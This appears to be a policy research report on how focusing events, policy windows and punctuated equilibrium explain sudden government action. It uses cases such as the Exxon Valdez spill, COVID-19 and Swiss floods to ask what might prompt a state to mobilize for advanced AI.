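# Focusing events, punctuated equilibrium and state mobilization for AI

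## What are focusing events, policy windows and punctuated equilibrium?

Focusing events, policy windows and punctuated equilibrium are three ideas from political science about when governments act. They are meant to explain why officials often know about a problem for years and do little, then pass major laws within months. Scholars developed them by studying American health care, transport, nuclear power and disasters. They also bear on what sort of event, if any, could lead a state to launch a very large AI effort of its own or take over those run by companies.

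The US Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about cleaning up oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, attributes the end of the deadlock to public outrage over the visible damage. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that most people in the aviation industry knew how lax American airport screening was well before September 11, 2001, and that security specialists did not regard rushing the cockpit as a new method of attack. Within two months of the attacks, Congress had passed the USA Patriot Act, a set of criminal-justice and intelligence measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. In both fields, specialists already knew about the danger, but the event suddenly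 drew many more people's attention to it.

### Focusing events

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He found that an indicator, meaning a regularly measured figure such as the unemployment rate, could worsen for a long time before officials took up the problem behind it. The problem usually also needed what he called "a little push" from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine.

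This definition is very broad. Almost any new law has some symbol or personal story behind it, so a scholar who looks hard enough will always find a "focusing event" after the fact, and the claim that such events change policy becomes nearly circular. Birkland narrowed the term in 1997, and in his 2019 paper he proposed dropping symbols and personal experience altogether, since neither happens at a definable time and place. Not everyone has followed him. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *During Disaster* that the advocacy coalition framework (a rival theory built around competing alliances of interest groups and officials) counts recessions and shifts in public opinion as "external shocks", and that some users of punctuated equilibrium theory count court rulings. The narrow definition is better for judging particular AI incidents, because an incident can fail to meet it.

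Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, contains five tests.

1. The event is sudden. An earthquake comes with no warning and a hurricane with a few days' warning. A slow build-up of disease cases leaves weeks or months in which officials can prepare.
2. It is relatively rare. Where similar accidents keep happening, specialists already have a routine for absorbing the next one.
3. It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of future harm. The second half matters a good deal for AI: a near miss or an alarming demonstration can pass this test with no casualties.
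4. The harm, actual or possible, falls on a definable place or "community of interest", meaning a group of people with a common stake. Air travel is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash puts many deaths in one place at one time, and so aviation produces more focusing events than the roads do.
5. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Officials then have no head start in which to settle on an account of what happened.

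Birkland calls an event that passes these tests a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell on the day it happens how much attention it will draw or what will come of it. He looked for an event's effects over the following two years.

DeLeo and colleagues applied the five tests for a focusing event to the COVID-19 pandemic. On a strict reading, it fails three. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden for American policymakers, because China reported the outbreak on December 31, 2019, and the United States did not report a case until January 20. It was also global rather than concentrated, and public health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did. Congress nevertheless enacted eleven pandemic laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that events and indicators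 lie on a continuum, and that an indicator that climbs fast enough can affect officials much as a disaster does. An event that fails the tests may therefore still matter, which is relevant to AI because much of the news about it arrives as measurements of what systems can do.

A sixth test, attribution, belongs alongside the five. An event passes it if people can say who or what caused the harm. Birkland's definition doesn't include this test, and a hurricane passes his tests even though nobody is to blame for it. The idea comes from Deborah Stone's 1989 article in Political Science Quarterly on causal stories, the competing accounts people in politics give of why a problem exists. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists Stone's four types of cause as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Natural disasters are accidental causes.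 A company that knowingly chooses profit over pollution control is an intentional one. A mechanical cause works through something or someone that carries out another person's design, and an inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with unintended effects.

Attribution should be tested separately because the accepted explanation of an event strongly influences the policy response. Birkland recounts that after September 11, most political leaders and news media described an attack on America and its values, and few described a failure of airport security. The laws that followed matched the first description, widening police and intelligence powers and creating the Department of Homeland Security. The official inquiry into what had gone wrong reported only in 2004. The Columbine school shooting of 1999 produced no such agreement. People blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools,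 and Congress legislated on what it had the power to change, chiefly criminal penalties and money for school security. When a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the damage was invisible and by all accounts nobody died, so the industry could tell Congress that the accident proved its safety systems worked.

A serious AI incident could plausibly be blamed on the developer, the user, a foreign government or an unintended malfunction, and each explanation suggests a different response. A clear culprit does not always make action more likely, though. DeLeo and colleagues observe that events are consistently more influential when people can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, partly because officials can then blame chance instead of defending their own record. The attribution test is therefore better for predicting the target of a response than for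 predicting whether there will be one.

### Policy windows

A policy window, also Kingdon's term, is a short period in which a government is unusually likely to adopt a proposal. He pictured policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have ready, and political conditions, such as which party holds office and how officials read the national mood. A window opens when the three can be joined. A focusing event can open one, as can a worsening indicator.

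Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that people often have to produce solutions before policymakers turn to a problem, because policymakers' attention tends to move elsewhere before anyone can work out options. They add that most windows close without major change. These conditions favour policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who have a preferred proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. After September 11, Congress considered aviation measures that went far beyond screening and cockpit doors, the two weaknesses the hijackers had used. The measures included better bomb detection and tighter checks on airport staff, and Birkland writes that aviation specialists had already been discussing most of them.

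Opponents of change also know that the window is short. Birkland describes delay as their best tactic. If they can slow the debate until the initial alarm passes, people begin to notice what the proposed remedy would cost. An event that seems to require action can therefore lead to months of argument without producing a law.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced punctuated equilibrium theory to the study of policy in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes long periods in which species barely change, broken by short bursts of rapid evolution. They observed a similar pattern in government policy. In most years, most programmes continue roughly as before, but occasionally one changes drastically, which is called a punctuation. Earlier theories tended to explain either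 stability or drastic change, and Baumgartner and Jones wanted a single explanation for both.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace punctuated equilibrium to the limits of attention. In their account, government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own community of specialists, while Congress and the president take up the prominent ones singly or a few at a time. Sometimes one interest dominates both such a community and the accepted way of understanding its issue, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Outsiders stay away, complaints lead to modest adjustments, and policy hardly changes. Vetoes and slow procedures add to the delay. Pressure can build for years, and if it eventually brings in outsiders with a different view of the issue, they may rewrite the rules and create new institutions that remain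 after attention fades.

American nuclear power is the standard example. As long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress ran it. Critics then linked it to danger and environmental damage, and other committees and a new regulator became involved. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland cites on this point, date the collapse of the old arrangement to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe killed the industry.

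US crime policy changed in the 1960s without a single identifiable trigger. Baumgartner and colleagues found that press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together in the late 1960s, as disorder spread through many American cities. Each apparently fed the others. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation. Baumgartner and colleagues compare such episodes to a pile of sand that grows grain by grain until part of it slides. A punctuation can follow one large event or a buildup of small ones. They also stress that getting an issue in front of Congress and the president is necessary for major change but doesn't guarantee it.

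A focusing event can open a policy window, and a window can end in a punctuation, but either step may fail. Windows and punctuations also occur without a focusing event, so asking only "what will be the Pearl Harbor of AI?" overlooks some of the ways large policy changes happen.

### State AI mobilization and a scale of response

In this literature, "mobilization" usually means that interest groups organize, as it does in Birkland's (1998) *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. *State AI mobilization*, a working term in this report, instead means a government's use of money, computing power, people and legal powers to build or take control of advanced AI on the scale of a crash programme. A crash programme is a state effort that puts exceptional money, authority and urgency behind one technical goal. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the familiar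 example. A research grant or a safety institute falls well short of that scale.

Saying an event "changed policy" can mean that it led to anything from a week of hearings to the seizure of an industry. This report uses a four-step scale, again as a working device, to distinguish these outcomes.

1. Attention: officials hold hearings, give speeches and commission reports, and nobody has to do anything differently.
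2. Rules and oversight: the government passes laws, sets standards or creates a regulator. The Oil Pollution Act belongs here.
3. Coordination and funding: the government pays for work towards a common goal and sets up bodies to organize it, but companies, agencies or local authorities still run their own operations. The federal crime grants of the late 1960s are a modest example. Spending of this kind amounts to mobilization only when it reaches the size and urgency of a crash programme.
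4. State direction or takeover: officials decide what gets built and by whom, with legal power to compel, or the state owns the effort outright.

The scale ranks policies by how much of the work the state takes on itself, not by how severe they are. A total ban on training large AI models would be drastic but would still count as a rule. Governments also don't have to go through the steps in order. A secret wartime programme can reach full state direction with almost no public attention.

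Most of the research concerns attention and rules, whereas state AI mobilization means funding on an exceptional scale, or direct control. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say that the joining of Kingdon's streams induces agenda-setting, which is the start of the policy process. Birkland says his original models measured how much the agenda grew around an event, not what people were saying about it. DeLeo and colleagues counted entries in the Congressional Record and articles in the New York Times. In the pandemic laws themselves, they found relief, testing and looser rules for existing programmes, but little that would restructure government to prevent another pandemic. They also caution that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing institutions. Punctuated equilibrium scholars study spending, which is closer to the question, but doubling crime grants is a far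 smaller step than launching a Manhattan Project. The evidence that disasters lead to hearings and safety laws is good, but it only weakly supports the claim that a disaster would lead a state to build advanced AI itself or take over the companies that do.

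## How does a sudden event change policy, and how often does it?

Even safety laws follow disasters less reliably than the famous cases suggest. Scholars of disaster policy describe the process as a sequence. An event exposes a fault in existing policy, and attention to the problem rises. Groups organize, some to widen the argument and others to contain it. Someone then attaches a ready proposal to the problem before officials' attention fades. A reform can fail at any of these stages. The reform that followed the Exxon Valdez spill got through all of them, but Congress took longer and needed more prompting than short accounts imply.

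### From the Exxon Valdez to the Oil Pollution Act

The Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound around midnight on March 23, 1989, and spilled nearly eleven million gallons of crude oil. The size of the spill alone doesn't explain its effect on policy. The Amoco Cadiz had spilled about 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, six times as much, and a decade later Congress still had not finished an oil spill bill. That spill damaged a foreign coast, and the failed response was foreign too. The Alaska spill happened in American waters under American law, which made the weakness of that law hard to ignore.

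Attention came quickly. Pictures of oil-coated birds and sea otters, and of workers in plastic suits cleaning the rocks, shocked the country and pushed Congress to investigate, according to NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency. Reformers then had to finish before the alarm faded. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, and DeLeo and colleagues compare it with Birkland's theory.

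Birkland (1998) found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. After the Exxon Valdez spill, expanding the issue meant arguing that any tanker could cause a similar spill on any American coast. Efforts to contain it were less open because, as Mulkern (2010) recalls in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups all agreed that the country needed a law. The Senate passed its bill on August 4, 1989, and the House passed a different one on November 8. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, blamed the delay that followed on the complexity of the legislation, which a committee of both chambers was trying to reconcile. The Texas Observer (1990) blamed the shipping and oil industries for holding it up, reporting that oil interests opposed a requirement that tankers have double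 hulls and that oil companies wanted federal liability rules that would override stricter state laws.

Reformers in 1989 already had a bill to start from. The House committee responsible for merchant shipping had held its first hearing on oil spill liability in the mid-1970s, and members had been arguing over versions of the legislation ever since. This was the ready proposal in Kingdon's scheme, and it helps explain how both chambers could vote within eight months of the accident. Without it, Congress would have spent the months of greatest public anger working out what to write. The spill supplied the problem. Political conditions had also changed because George Mitchell of Maine, who led the fight to protect the state laws, had become Senate majority leader that January. Kingdon called the joining of these three streams "coupling".

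The Exxon Valdez spill alone may not have been enough to get the Oil Pollution Act passed. NOAA notes that three more spills followed in the summer of 1989. In June 1990, while the bill was stuck in committee, tankers had accidents off New York and off Galveston, Texas, where the Norwegian supertanker Mega Borg burned and leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Crow suggested at the time that these accidents might push Congress to act. President Bush signed the bill on August 18, 1990, two months after those accidents and just under seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The timing is consistent with Crow's suggestion but doesn't prove it. Chief Judge Harry Edwards later summarized this history in an appeals court opinion as "Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act", and most retellings shorten it in the same way.

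The Act raised the penalties for oil pollution and, as Judge Paez summarized it in another appeals case, set up rules for making tankers safer and for preventing and responding to spills. It required double hulls and let states impose stricter liability, so the oil companies lost on both sticking points, but they gained time. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* lists the deadlines in the new law: six months for the Coast Guard to draw the boundaries of its response areas, another year to write plans for them, two years to write the rules for industry's own plans, and a further year for companies to submit these and the Coast Guard to review them. By its estimate, the first ship would sail under an approved plan in about August 1993, long after the press had turned to other subjects.

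The 2010 blowout of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez but led to less legislation. Mulkern, writing that August, found Congress struggling over its response much as it had in 1989 and 1990, but this time the deadlock lasted. The House passed a bill, the Senate never did, and Congress enacted nothing comparable to the 1990 Act on safety and liability. Possible explanations include sharper divisions between the parties and the fact that the 1990 Act had already filled the most obvious gaps.

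The proposal that is ready may also not be the one experts favour. In the winter of 2013–14, floods covered the Somerset Levels, a low-lying part of south-west England. The government responded by adopting dredging, which its Environment Agency had moved away from. *We cannot let this happen again* (2017) uses interviews and press coverage to trace how this old option returned once the three streams met. The flood led to demands for action, and dredging was familiar, visible and available.

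### Why earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents differ

Birkland's 1998 comparison is the best-known attempt to explain why similar amounts of harm lead to such different politics. He compared how two kinds of natural disaster (earthquakes and hurricanes) and two kinds of industrial accident (oil spills and nuclear accidents) affected the agenda of the US Congress. His main evidence was who testified at congressional hearings, what they spoke about, and whether they defended or attacked existing policy. He found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in a field, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilize. The size of these effects depends on the type of event and on the policy community, meaning the officials, experts, companies and campaigners who regularly work on an issue.

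No mass movement formed around either earthquakes or hurricanes. But a professional community of seismologists and engineers had pushed for a federal earthquake research and safety programme, and won one in 1977. After an earthquake, they had ideas to offer on building standards and prediction. Hurricanes caused damage far more regularly, yet no equally organized group was pressing Congress to prevent it, and the hearings that followed hurricanes were largely about relief money.

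Industrial accidents have culprits, so people take opposing sides over them. After an oil spill, environmental groups had photographs to show and a company to blame, and the industry had to defend itself. Nuclear power had the most organized opponents and defenders of all four fields, but they had little to argue over after Three Mile Island because the damage was invisible.

The same kind of event can lead to a relief package in one field and a new regulatory regime in another, depending on who was organized beforehand. AI is probably closer to nuclear power than to hurricanes, since companies, safety researchers and critics are already in place and much of the harm they argue about is hard to see. Birkland compared only four fields in one country, and the nuclear field had only one very prominent American accident. He could show convincingly that policy communities matter, but four fields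 are too few to estimate how often an event leads to reform.

### How often do disasters lead to reform?

To find out how often sudden events change policy, researchers have to start with the events and record what followed, including when nothing did. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They were testing what they call the disaster-reform hypothesis, the idea that frequent or severe disasters push governments to improve their policies.

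Their policy data come from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN agreement of 2005 on reducing disaster risk. Under it, governments graded their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). Their disaster data come from EM-DAT, an international database, from which they took 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. For each country they then calculated two figures:

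- policy change = average score in 2011–2015 minus average score in 2007–2011
- hazard index = average for 2007–2011 divided by the country's long-term average

They calculated the second figure separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, using long-term averages over the previous 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. An index above 1 means a country had a few years that were worse than its long-term average. If the hypothesis is right, such countries should show bigger improvements afterwards.

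Nohrstedt and colleagues found that about three quarters of countries reported better policy in the second period, but those that had suffered more from disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and allowing for income, starting scores and type of hazard made little difference. Chile and Japan, for example, both had economic losses several times their long-term averages, and Japan's included those from the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear disaster of 2011. Chile reported an improvement of 0.85 points, the second-largest of any country, while Japan reported no change.

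This is the broadest test available, but several features of the design could hide a real effect. Governments graded themselves, and the researchers checked the grades against outside evidence for only two countries, Chile and Swaziland. A severe disaster might lead honest officials to give themselves lower grades by revealing faults they hadn't noticed. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little to gain from inflating the grades, since no money or penalty depended on them.

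The timing worries me at least as much as the grading, because many reforms are quick and the researchers count disasters in the same years that supply each country's starting score. A government that suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed by 2010 would have raised its starting score, and so would show less change afterwards. Birkland looked for effects within two years of an event, and this method is worst at detecting reforms that happen that quickly.

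The measure is also narrow. Japan scored zero over a period in which it abolished its nuclear safety agency and created a new regulator, a change the Hyogo activities were not designed to capture. Small death tolls can also produce very different index scores. Floods and storms killed 21 people in Australia during the period and 15 in Canada, which gave Australia a score of 2.94 and Canada 0.41, though neither toll is a national trauma. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more disaster reliably brings more reform, but it is weak evidence about the very rare shock that a whole country remembers.

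Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified thirteen major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020. Each was of a size expected only once in several decades, and either hit at least five cantons (the Swiss states) or caused more than 500 million francs of damage. They found three "paradigm shifts", meaning changes in the basic goals of flood policy and not merely in its budgets or techniques, and linked them to the floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005. The other ten floods led to no such shift, although some led to smaller legal changes.

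The three floods were the costliest of the thirteen, at roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 2.8 billion francs in adjusted terms. Neither deaths nor the number of cantons affected distinguishes them from the rest. The 1910 flood killed 27 people and led only to minor revisions, while the floods of 1987 and 2005 killed eight and six.

The other difference was that someone was already pressing for change. Before the 1868 flood, the Swiss Forestry Association had warned that deforestation made floods worse, but without much success. The flood made its argument more persuasive, and national laws on forests and river engineering followed in 1876 and 1877. The 1978 flood reached thirteen cantons and strengthened the case for keeping buildings out of danger zones, but the 1979 planning law didn't include that idea. By 1987, environmental groups, experts and officials had built a stronger coalition for giving rivers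 more room. The flood that year hit only five cantons, but it helped them win a new hydraulic engineering law in 1991.

Glaus and colleagues conclude that neither press coverage nor parliamentary activity was decisive, which seems to contradict much of the theory. The evidence for this is weak, because their newspaper counts begin only in 1910 and the 1868 flood prompted fundraising campaigns across the country and abroad. That leaves 1987 as the main case of a major shift without unusual attention. They also point out that cantons and technical officials mostly handle Swiss flood policy, so experts could change it without much help from the newspapers.

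The 2005 case is also doubtful because the shift in policy was well under way before the flood. Switzerland had set up its national platform on natural hazards in 1997 and issued the new flood guideline in 2001. The flood probably strengthened a change officials had already chosen. If so, only two of the thirteen floods clearly helped change the direction of policy, and in both cases the change took years.

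### Repeated events and blocked ones

Birkland includes rarity in his definition of a focusing event, but O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, argues that rarity matters less than an accumulation of events. DeLeo and colleagues conclude from her work that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, but that repeated experience of the same problem can, and that the experience of neighbouring places may also count. The oil spills of 1989 and 1990 fit this account. Each chamber of Congress passed a bill after the Exxon Valdez spill, but it took further spills, or at least more time, for the two bills to become one law.

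This seems to conflict with the work of Nohrstedt and colleagues, who counted events and found no effect. The two findings may be compatible, because a country can have many floods that each reveal a different weakness, or that officials regard as ordinary bad luck. Accumulation should matter mainly when people see the events as instances of one unsolved problem, and a yearly count doesn't measure whether they do.

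American school shootings are the clearest example of events that recur with little effect on policy. DeLeo and colleagues observe that these shootings draw enormous attention and reach the agenda but do not often lead to policy change. They attribute this to the depth of the conflict. Once a shooting puts the issue before Congress, every side floods the debate with its own account of the cause and its own solution, partly to keep the others from being heard, so more attention produces more argument. Congress did pass a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but by then more than twenty years had passed since Columbine, with many shootings in between.

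The spills and the shootings both show that events can draw plenty of attention without settling a policy dispute. In 1989 the parties disagreed about tanker hulls and state liability laws but both wanted to prevent spills, whereas on guns they disagree about the aim itself, and another shooting does little to change that.

### Slow crises and tired audiences

COVID-19 fails three of the five criteria for a focusing event, yet it dominated Congress's agenda. DeLeo and colleagues compared its effect on the agenda with that of earlier outbreaks. They counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times for each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and related these counts to the number of cases worldwide.

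DeLeo and colleagues report that an additional 1.73 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter were associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the Congressional Record. That figure looks too low, because their statistical model uses a logarithmic scale, on which their estimate of 0.706 means roughly a doubling. They advise caution about the estimate, which rests on only the first nine months of the pandemic. Either way, attention did not simply follow the number of cases, since about eight additional human cases of avian influenza were associated with roughly a third more entries.

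From this they developed a typology with two dimensions: how fast the signs of a problem accumulate, and how long its effects last.

| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Signs accumulate slowly | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s. US policymakers paid little attention. | Avian influenza. Officials had time to prepare, and revisited emergency organization and vaccine liability law. |
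| Signs accumulate fast | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters, terrorist attacks. Attention rises sharply and fades, usually leaving limited adjustments. | COVID-19. The crisis dominates the agenda and opens several windows, with relief coming first. |

A long crisis can open more than one window for policy change. Congress created a loan programme for small businesses in March 2020 and changed its rules within a few months, after those businesses complained about them. Governments rarely get to correct their first response during a short event such as a plane crash. But a long emergency also keeps officials busy, so larger reforms have to wait.

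The typology is less good at predicting results. It puts terrorist attacks and most disasters among the events that should lead to little learning, yet the same article credits September 11 and the Exxon Valdez spill with substantial policy changes. DeLeo and colleagues accept that neither speed nor duration is enough to bring about reform, and that whether officials act is ultimately a political question.

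COVID-19 may also have changed how people react to other disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares public interest in 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after, using a year of Google searches for each. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is that a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarization, has made it harder for any one event to hold attention. Unlike DeLeo and colleagues, this article treats the pandemic as a massive focusing event.

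If the numbing is real, an event today would have to be more dramatic than one in 2015 to get the same attention. But six hurricanes in each group is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in where they land and what they destroy. People may also now do some of their searching on other services. Fewer searches needn't mean that Congress does less, either, and the Swiss flood of 1987 shows that policy can change without much public excitement.

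### The error of counting only the successes

Lists of disasters that led to laws can't be used to work out how often disasters lead to laws, because they include a disaster only if a law followed it. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a legal article subtitled "Legislation in the wake of a crisis", gives a typical list. The discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State led to the Superfund clean-up law, the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India led to an American law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the Oil Pollution Act.

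The Swiss figures show how large the error can be. A major flood preceded each of the three paradigm shifts, so someone who looked only at the shifts would find a success rate of 100 percent. But there were thirteen floods, and a shift followed three of them, or 23 percent. Only this second rate helps predict what will happen after the next flood.

Even the 23 percent has to be compared with how often policy changes when there has been no disaster. *Understanding policy change in flood risk management* (2017) proposes a model in which policy changes in bursts after national floods and gradually in the years between them. Most countries in Nohrstedt and colleagues' data improved their scores whether or not disasters had hit them unusually hard. Where disasters are common, a reform will follow one by chance. Ten of the thirteen Swiss floods fell between 1978 and 2014, never more than nine years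 apart, so any flood law passed in those years would have followed a recent flood, whether or not the flood prompted it.

A definition can introduce the same error. Glaus and colleagues call a flood a "focusing event" only if it helped bring about major change, so focusing events change policy by definition. Birkland's term "potential focusing event" avoids this because it doesn't require that change followed.

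Defenders of case studies can fairly reply that an average near zero is consistent with disasters having no effect, but also with their leading to reform in some countries and to retrenchment or exhaustion in others. The scores of individual countries did vary widely, from a gain of 1.55 points in Swaziland to a loss of 1.21 in Togo. An average also can't show details such as the Forestry Association's ignored warnings or the argument over double hulls. Nohrstedt and colleagues agree with much of this. They describe natural hazards as potential focusing events whose effects depend on politics, and they chose pairs such as Chile and Japan so that others could study them closely.

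A historian can always find some condition that was present when reform happened and absent when it didn't. With three successes and a dozen possible conditions, several will fit by luck. Researchers can guard against this by naming the conditions in advance. For a state AI programme, that would mean finding out before any shock whether officials, companies or legislators already had a plan for one, and whether they were strong enough to carry it through as attention faded.

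## Why does government policy move in jumps?

Some large policy changes come without a disaster, and most disasters lead to no large change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked for causes inside government: who controls an issue, how many issues officials can attend to at once, and how many people have to agree before policy can change. They treat disasters as one of several possible triggers. In their account, a long period of inaction is part of why the eventual change is so large.

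### How a policy monopoly breaks down

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a policy monopoly is protected mainly by the issue's *image*, the accepted way of understanding it. While that image is favorable, officials can answer a complaint with a small concession, which relieves the pressure for a larger one. Political scientists call this negative feedback, because each push for change meets a response that keeps policy roughly where it was.

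Challengers begin by attacking the image. If they can link the issue to danger or waste, they have a better chance of moving it to a new *venue*, such as another committee, agency or court, whose members owe nothing to the old arrangement and may gain from taking the issue up. Hearings there give reporters something to cover, and the coverage attracts more politicians, who hold more hearings. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. It lasts until a new arrangement settles in, and that arrangement may itself become a monopoly.

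Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, return to pesticides, one of the cases in the 1993 book. Until the mid-1950s Americans largely regarded DDT as a marvel of modern technology, and the federal government supported spraying it over large parts of the country. The share of press articles favourable to pesticides averaged 93 percent before 1957 and 29 percent afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, often credited with turning the public against DDT, came out in 1962, five years after press coverage had changed tone. The new Environmental Protection Agency took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture in 1970 and banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The image changed before the venue, as the theory would predict, but the "punctuation" took fifteen years.

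### Scarce attention and institutional friction

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, by Jones and Baumgartner, later gave a more general explanation that doesn't depend on any particular monopoly. It starts from the observation that politicians have far more information than they have the attention to use. Lobbyists, think tanks and agencies all supply information, partly because a rival will if they don't, and Congress has set up agencies to produce reports.

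An ideal government would combine all its indicators into one weighted index and adjust policy each year by a matching amount. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the yearly changes would then follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because the sum of many separate influences tends to have that shape. Real officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until they no longer can, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". In their example, policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

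They illustrated the argument by adding up five streams of random numbers, none of which followed a bell curve. With equal weights, the totals came close to forming a bell curve. They then gave one stream 80 percent of the weight and the other four 5 percent each, which produced more totals near the average and more very far from it than a bell curve has. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, is 3 for a bell curve. It rose from 2.94 with equal weights to 5.65 with unequal ones.

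Officials who notice a problem still have to get others to agree on what to do. The vetoes and procedures that stand in the way are called institutional friction. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates it with Social Security, the US public pension system. Congress made major amendments to the Social Security Act in 1939, but the programme was still small. Over the next decade Congress made only two minor changes, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for more, advisory commissions supported them, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. The bill that Truman signed in August 1950 raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly widened coverage, and inflation-adjusted spending rose by 71 percent in two years. The paper describes no disaster that prompted the change. Reformers had been making much the same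 case since 1939, and opponents had blocked them until then.

### A worked example

Friction turns steady pressure into sudden change. Suppose a problem adds one unit of pressure every year, and the government acts only when more than five units have built up. When it acts, it deals with all of them.

| Year | New pressure | Pressure waiting | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
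| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A government without a threshold would have changed policy by one unit each year. By the end of year 6, both governments have made six units of change, but the one with a threshold has made them all at once. Anyone who looked only at year 6 for a cause would find nothing unusual. A jump in policy therefore doesn't require a jump in the problem, so gradual progress in AI could eventually lead to an abrupt government response.

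A higher threshold means a longer wait and a larger correction. With a threshold of ten, the government does nothing for ten years and then changes policy by eleven units. Small concessions also delay the correction. If the government had dealt with half of each year's new pressure as it arrived, the rest would not have passed the original threshold of five until year 11.

The effect of an accident depends on when it happens. An accident that adds two units in year 4 brings the accumulated pressure to six, and the government acts two years early. The same accident in year 1 brings the pressure to only three, and the government does not act. This may partly explain why similar disasters have had such different political effects.

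The example simplifies a computer simulation in which Jones and Baumgartner sent a million random signals to a model government that acted only when pressure passed a threshold. Signals could be negative as well as positive, so pressure sometimes fell before the government acted. Whenever friction was appreciable, the simulation produced more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would. Changes in real American budgets departed even further from a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner attributed the difference mainly to positive feedback, which they had left out of the simulation. Friction can explain why a government waits and then has to catch up, but not how a bandwagon carries policy well past that point.

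### What the US budget shows

Researchers can't measure political pressure directly, so they mostly study its results. They take every category of government spending, calculate how much each changed from one year to the next, and look at the shape of all the changes together. The usual summary is L-kurtosis, which compares the gaps between changes drawn at random:

- λ₂ = half the average gap between two randomly drawn changes
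- λ₄ = a quarter of the average of (X₄ − X₁) − 3(X₃ − X₂), where X₁ to X₄ are four randomly drawn changes in order of size
- L-kurtosis = λ₄ ÷ λ₂

The expression in the second line takes the gap between the largest and smallest of four changes and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two. For changes of 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, it equals 3 − 3 = 0. If the largest change is 60 percent instead of 5, it equals 58 − 3 = 55. A high L-kurtosis means that most changes are close together while a few are very far from the rest. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

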